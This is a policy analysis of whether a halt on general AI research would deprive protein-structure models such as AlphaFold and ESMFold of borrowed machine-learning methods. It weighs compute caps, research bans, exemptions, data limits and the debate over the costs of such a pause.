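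The dependence argument rests on the assumption that a halt would stop general AI research. The Statement on Superintelligence and Aguirre's plan would largely allow that research to continue, and researchers could still publish a successor to the transformer. MIRI's draft would stop most of it, though it would leave room for methods that help only with proteins. The two milder plans may have to become stricter over time, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better algorithms are likely to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. Governments that wanted a halt to last for decades would then have to keep lowering the compute limit, restrict research on methods, or both.

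## Counterfactual reasoning: would a halt starve narrow models of methods?

Nobody seems to have published the dependence argument in full. The closest is a passage in *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on AI ethics. It notes that transformers began in language processing and later became a preferred design for images too, and warns that strict but subjective ethical rules could severely limit such transfers. The passage is about ethics rules rather than a halt, and does not estimate how much would be lost.

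We can roughly estimate the effect of a halt by picking a past date, supposing that all general-purpose deep learning research stopped then while work on proteins continued, and checking which parts of later protein models already existed.

### Stopping research at four dates

The table goes by when papers first appeared online, which for BERT and noisy student was the year before their formal publication.

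| Research stops | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Has residual connections and recycling; lacks the transformer, masked training, row and column attention, and noisy student | Has residual connections; lacks the transformer, masked training and rotary embeddings | Has the 2015 principle of diffusion; lacks the transformer and any recipe that gave good pictures |
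| End of 2019 | Has everything except one of the two papers on row and column attention | Lacks rotary embeddings | Lacks the diffusion recipes of 2020 and 2022 |
| End of 2022 | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Today | Complete | Complete | Complete |

A stop in early 2017 would have done the most damage. The first AlphaFold could still have entered CASP in 2018, because its residual network dated from 2015. But the transformer paper came out in June 2017, so all three later models would have lacked their main building block. Protein researchers would still have had the older forms of attention that translation systems combined with recurrent networks, and they might have developed those further.

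It is hard to judge how much worse AlphaFold 2 would have been without the transformer. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a transcript of one of his talks, Jumper says that replacing the older convolutional network with a transformer leaves accuracy "about the same", though he gives no figures for the comparison. He says real improvement came only when his team combined ideas from the transformer with many others and experimented at length. If he is right, a team without the transformer would have lacked only one of many ideas, although much of the finished design was built around it.

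DeepMind started rebuilding AlphaFold in the summer of 2019, and by the end of that year almost all the general-purpose methods it would use in AlphaFold 2 were available. A halt at that point would have left ESM-2 without rotary embeddings, which date from 2021. The older ESM-1b worked without them but was less accurate. Meta also changed other things between the two models, so rotary embeddings probably explain only part of the difference.

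A halt in 2019 would have affected AlphaFold 3 most, because it uses diffusion, and the first diffusion model to make high-quality images appeared in June 2020. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which handles a similar range of molecules without diffusion, is a rough example of what might have been built instead. It placed far fewer ligands correctly than AlphaFold 3, but the two models also differ in training data, computation and much else, so diffusion accounts for an unknown share of AlphaFold 3's lead.

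A halt at the end of 2022 would still have left all three models with the methods they needed, though only just, because Karras and colleagues had published their diffusion recipe that June. Later models would have lacked methods they use. Evo 2's replacement for attention builds on a 2023 design for language models, and Kanzi's method of turning symbols back into protein structures came from image tokenizers of 2025.

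A halt today would not affect any of the three, since they already exist. Its effect on their successors is unknown because the methods it would prevent have not been invented. In early 2017, for example, nobody could have predicted that a halt would deprive protein science of the transformer.

### Delays between publication and use

The time between a method's publication and its use in a protein model gives a rough idea of how soon scientists would notice a halt.

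| Method | First published | Protein model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks | December 2015 | RaptorX-Contact, September 2016 | 9 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | AlphaFold 2 at CASP, November 2020 | 3 years 5 months |
| BERT's masked training | October 2018 | First ESM model, April 2019 | 6 months |
| Diffusion with good pictures | June 2020 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | 3 years 11 months |
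| The 2022 diffusion recipe | June 2022 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | 1 year 11 months |

On these figures, protein researchers would start to miss new methods about six months after a complete stop and would notice the full effect after about four years. Until then, they would still be taking up methods from before the stop. If the stop happened today, the first effects would appear in mid-2027 and the full effect in late 2030.

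There are only five cases, and all are successes. A method that goes unused for ten years before it transforms a science would lengthen the average delay, but we can't identify such a case until the ten years have passed. The delay also depends on the starting point. Diffusion took nine years to reach AlphaFold 3 if we count from the 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. Other models also applied attention and diffusion to proteins before the AlphaFold models did. The Structured Transformer used attention to design proteins in 2019, and DiffDock used diffusion to predict how drugs fit into them in 2022.

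Recent borrowing has sometimes been much faster. Kanzi's developers took ideas from image tokenizers that had come out the same year. The effects of a halt today would therefore probably show up sooner than they would have in 2017.

The length of the halt matters more than exactly how long new methods take to reach protein models. By the end of a five-year halt, these models would lack 1 to 4.5 years' worth of methods that would otherwise have reached them. By the end of a 30-year halt, they would lack at least 26 years' worth. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want their halt to last until the dangers have been dealt with, potentially for decades, so the delays can help defend a short pause but not their proposal.

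### A compute limit or a ban on research

The replay so far assumes that all research stops. If only compute had been limited, most research would have continued. Suppose that from early 2017 no training run could exceed 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft would require no approval. The transformer, BERT and the diffusion recipes all took far less compute than this limit, so they could have appeared when they did.

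The cap would have affected the protein models more directly. AlphaFold 2's final training run falls under it, but ESMFold uses the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so Meta would have had to use the 650-million-parameter version instead. In Meta's own tests, ESMFold scored 1.2 points lower on the CASP14 proteins and 1.7 points lower on CAMEO with the smaller version.

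AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much compute as the cap allows. If it gained most of its accuracy early in training, as OpenFold did, DeepMind could have stopped at a quarter of the compute and still had a useful model, though probably a less accurate one. This is a guess, because OpenFold has a different design from AlphaFold 3.

A ban on research into general training methods would have had the opposite effect. DeepMind could have used unlimited compute, but only with general methods that predated the ban, so the losses would have been close to those in the first table. An exemption for applied work would have allowed the transformer only if regulators had treated it as a translation project.

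A treaty that contains both rules, as MIRI's draft does, would add the two kinds of loss together.

### The premises one by one

Only a modest version of the dependence argument's first premise holds up, that narrow scientific models made their great advances with borrowed methods. AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher than the first AlphaFold. Many researchers credited its built-in symmetry for its success, but Jumper says that symmetry accounts for only two or three of those points. He credits the rest to the combined effect of many "midscale ideas", some borrowed and some DeepMind's own. AlphaFold 2 as DeepMind built it needed the borrowed ideas, but nobody has worked out what share of the 30 points they produced.

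The second premise is that those methods come from general AI research. They do come from general-purpose deep learning research, but mostly not from attempts to build general-purpose AI systems. The main exception is OpenAI's scaling laws.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible position for other reasons in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too vague and contested a goal to guide a whole field, and that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead. One problem they list is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

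Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI research should pursue specific goals instead of AGI. AlphaFold 2 fits their view, because it built on methods developed for translating sentences and labelling photographs. The field could drop AGI as an aim and still produce methods that biologists can use. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recall that the field neglected deep learning for decades, partly because gatekeepers disfavoured unpopular research. Officials with the legal power to decide which methods people may study could make the same mistake.

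The third premise is that a halt would stop general AI research. A research ban would stop it, but a compute limit mostly would not. Many advocates of a halt want something milder than either of MIRI's rules. PauseAI, for example, calls in its *FAQ* for a ban on more powerful general systems and expects most future AI models to remain legal.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument in The Cognitive Revolution's recorded debate *Superintelligence*. He describes AI development as splitting into two paths, one towards superintelligence and one towards controllable tools like AlphaFold. He expects safety standards like those for medicines to noticeably slow only the first.

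Tegmark's opponent, Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, doubts that a law could separate the two. He argues that a ban based on any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that people want, such as one that had solved the open problems of mathematics and advanced several sciences. Ball also remarks, while discussing the risk of engineered viruses, that the Arc Institute's DNA models have the same architecture as ChatGPT. That is not quite right for Evo 2, but its design also came from research on language models, so the correction hardly helps Tegmark on the question of shared methods.

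That leaves the fourth premise, that nothing else would supply the missing methods. Most replies to the dependence argument are attacks on it.

### Old methods and home-grown ones

Scientists would not lose the methods they already have. *OpenProteinSet* reports that an outside group trained its own copy of AlphaFold 2 on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. On 90 protein domains from the 2022 CASP, the copy averaged a GDT of 73.8 and DeepMind's original averaged 74.6, a difference far smaller than the margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. By maximum speed, 44 A100s equal about 14 H100s, just under the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

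However, copying a design is easier than surpassing it, and this copy was not fully independent. The group used DeepMind's trained weights to predict the structures for self-distillation, because retraining everything from scratch would have cost too much.

There may also be plenty of unused ideas in the literature. The principle of diffusion had been public for seven years when DiffDock applied it to drugs. In 2025, Pairmixer sped up structure prediction by dropping attention and keeping an operation that DeepMind had published in 2021. Nobody knows how many such ideas remain. Researchers tend to use the easiest ones first, so if nobody added new ones, the existing ideas would probably yield less each year.

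Scientists can also invent methods themselves, as DeepMind's protein team did. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) recalls that after the first AlphaFold the team spent time on predicting structures without evolutionary information, to work out how to build physics into the network. Chemists have made comparable contributions with message passing, and weather forecasters with their own training scores.

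It is uncertain how quickly narrow models would advance under a halt. After the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the first AlphaFold had stayed within the usual bounds of academic progress. AlphaFold 2 went well beyond them. DeepMind had more engineers and chips than a university group, so borrowed methods cannot fully explain the result. But its protein team worked at a company where other people developed general methods every day, and a research ban would have stopped that work.

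### Exemptions and dual-use methods

Supporters of a halt often promise to exempt applied science. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares favour exempting medical AI if it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a similar exemption.

But an exemption covers an application, and a method can have many applications. If a method invented for proteins also made chatbots cheaper to train, a government enforcing a halt would have a reason to restrict it.

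Past experience suggests that a halt would rarely block methods designed around the special features of molecules. Chatbots, for example, do not depend on three-dimensional symmetry or message passing.

A halt would be more likely to block a broader invention. A way to train on any long sequence with a tenth of the compute could help biology more than another geometric refinement, but it would be just as useful to a company training chatbots. The exemption would therefore be least reliable for the methods that help the most areas of science.

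Leahy and Alfour wrote *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include techniques, equipment and existing AI systems. They count even AlphaFold as a precursor, citing it as one example with scientific value. They would not ban precursors outright, and they oppose any country giving them up alone, but they want international agreements to regulate and monitor them.

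Their worry about techniques is understandable. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73, almost 600 times less. Cheaper computing presumably explains part of the fall. To the extent that better methods explain the rest, each published improvement means more people can afford to train dangerous systems.

Officials would also have to guard against abuse of the exemption. Beren, who wants a pause aimed only at AI that could improve itself, expects people to argue that training AI on machine-learning research also helps it with biology. Regulators who accepted that argument could end up permitting the system they had meant to prevent. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Both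 problems would lead a cautious regulator to read the exemption narrowly, which would exclude some protein research.

Early restrictions could also block work whose importance only becomes clear later. *Atomist or Holist?* gives an example from chess. In 2004 a programmer released the code of a chess engine called Fruit, and others improved on its ideas, which led to today's engines, such as Stockfish. If someone had blocked Fruit because it looked unimportant, the later engines might never have followed. AlphaFold 2 could also have been misjudged early, because it was worse than its predecessor for months.

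### Laboratory data, money and chips

Solving some of the remaining problems in structure prediction may not require a new architecture. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a 2026 review, covers proteins that change from one fold to a quite different one. Researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 on a version of the Protein Data Bank without proteins' alternative shapes. The resulting model, CFold, predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, but most of these involved small or moderate changes, and it systematically failed on fold-switching proteins. A diffusion model called EigenFold also did poorly on them, as did an approach based on masked language modelling.

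If three quite different designs fail at the same task, the most likely cause is something they share, such as training data with few examples of a protein in both folds. In that case, a halt on new architectures would do little to slow progress on this problem, and more experiments would help. But a fourth design might still succeed. The first AlphaFold's convolutions also seemed to have reached a limit, until a new design trained on much the same data got past it.

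Experiments are also slow and expensive. Jumper estimates that determining one protein structure takes a year or two and costs about $100,000. He counts about 200,000 known structures and 12,000 new ones a year, so doubling the collection would take about 17 years at the present pace. It would cost roughly $20 billion, about 3% of what four technology companies were on course to spend on AI data centres in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who miss the pace of AI should speed up other sciences, for instance by letting biochemists do more experiments. But more money can't speed up every step. Jumper mentions a paper whose crystals took more than a year to form.

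Jumper thinks research matters more than people realise. He concludes from OpenFold's success with small training sets that the research behind AlphaFold 2 helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have. That is probably an overestimate, but even a tenfold increase would take 150 years at 12,000 structures a year, so laboratories couldn't make up for the loss of a breakthrough that size by collecting more data. But much of that research was specific to proteins, and most proposals for a halt would allow such work to continue.

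A halt could also reduce the money and chips available to scientists, since AI companies pay for much of the chip development that biologists benefit from. Beren predicts that a well-aimed pause would have the opposite effect, because AI companies would turn to fields like biology and stay in business by selling specialised systems. Beren also expects that without a pause, laboratories racing towards self-improving AI would outbid everyone else for computing power. If so, scientists would lose some of their current chip supply with or without a halt, so that supply is the wrong baseline for judging a halt's effects.

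This depends on companies redirecting their spending. They might spend less if their investors had been paying for a chance at general AI and saw no comparable profit in biology. Beren also concedes that AI would be less capable in the long run than without the pause, and that progress in other fields would gradually fall behind.

According to *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Demis Hassabis once hoped the world's best scientists would spend a decade or two working carefully towards general AI, in a joint project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. In the meantime, narrow tools like AlphaFold would have delivered cures and new materials. General research would have continued slowly under this plan instead of stopping, so the tools would not have run out of new methods.

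### Whether the loss is worth it

Some supporters of a halt accept that it would hold back useful technology. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people would miss out on new AI developments, but doubt that many are clamouring for them. Tegmark would rather wait 20 years for superintelligence than get it in three and lose control of it. All three consider slower progress on models like AlphaFold a small loss compared with human extinction. Opponents who think extinction is unlikely will give that loss more weight.

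The closest exchange on this subject is in the comments on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by Matthew Barnett (2026), who is not the Barnett at MIRI. One reader proposed speeding up beneficial tools while slowing down language models. The reader argued that most of AI's scientific advances so far had come from biological applications like AlphaFold, and that these are distinct from the language models that cause most of the problems.

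This describes the finished products fairly, but it leaves out the methods they share. ESMFold contains a language model trained on proteins with a method developed for text. The reader's plan could still work if slowing down language models meant limiting their size, but banning research on how to train them would be a problem because narrow models like ESMFold use methods from that research.

Matthew Barnett rejected the plan for a different reason. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many kinds of jobs, because medical progress also depends on manufacturing, distribution and other industries. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. He adds that the agents'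 usefulness is what makes them dangerous, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

If he is right, tool AI would disappoint its advocates even with an unlimited supply of new methods. The dependence argument would also matter less, because the lack of agents would be a much bigger drawback of a halt than a shortage of methods for AlphaFold's successors.

In his essay, he also writes that he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The first delay reduces the risk a hundred times more per year than the second, and he does not say what he would choose between those two rates. He estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. That estimate is too high, because about 60 million people die each year from all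 causes, or about 600 million in a decade, and AI would not have saved them all.

His estimate also doesn't separate the lives that narrow tools could save from those that only general agents could. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) reports not having seen a great analysis of how much benefit a pause would forgo, and suggests a scenario for producing one. The developers of today's best models would release them openly, and each team could then use perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year to update them. Forecasters could estimate how much medicine and science would still advance under those limits.
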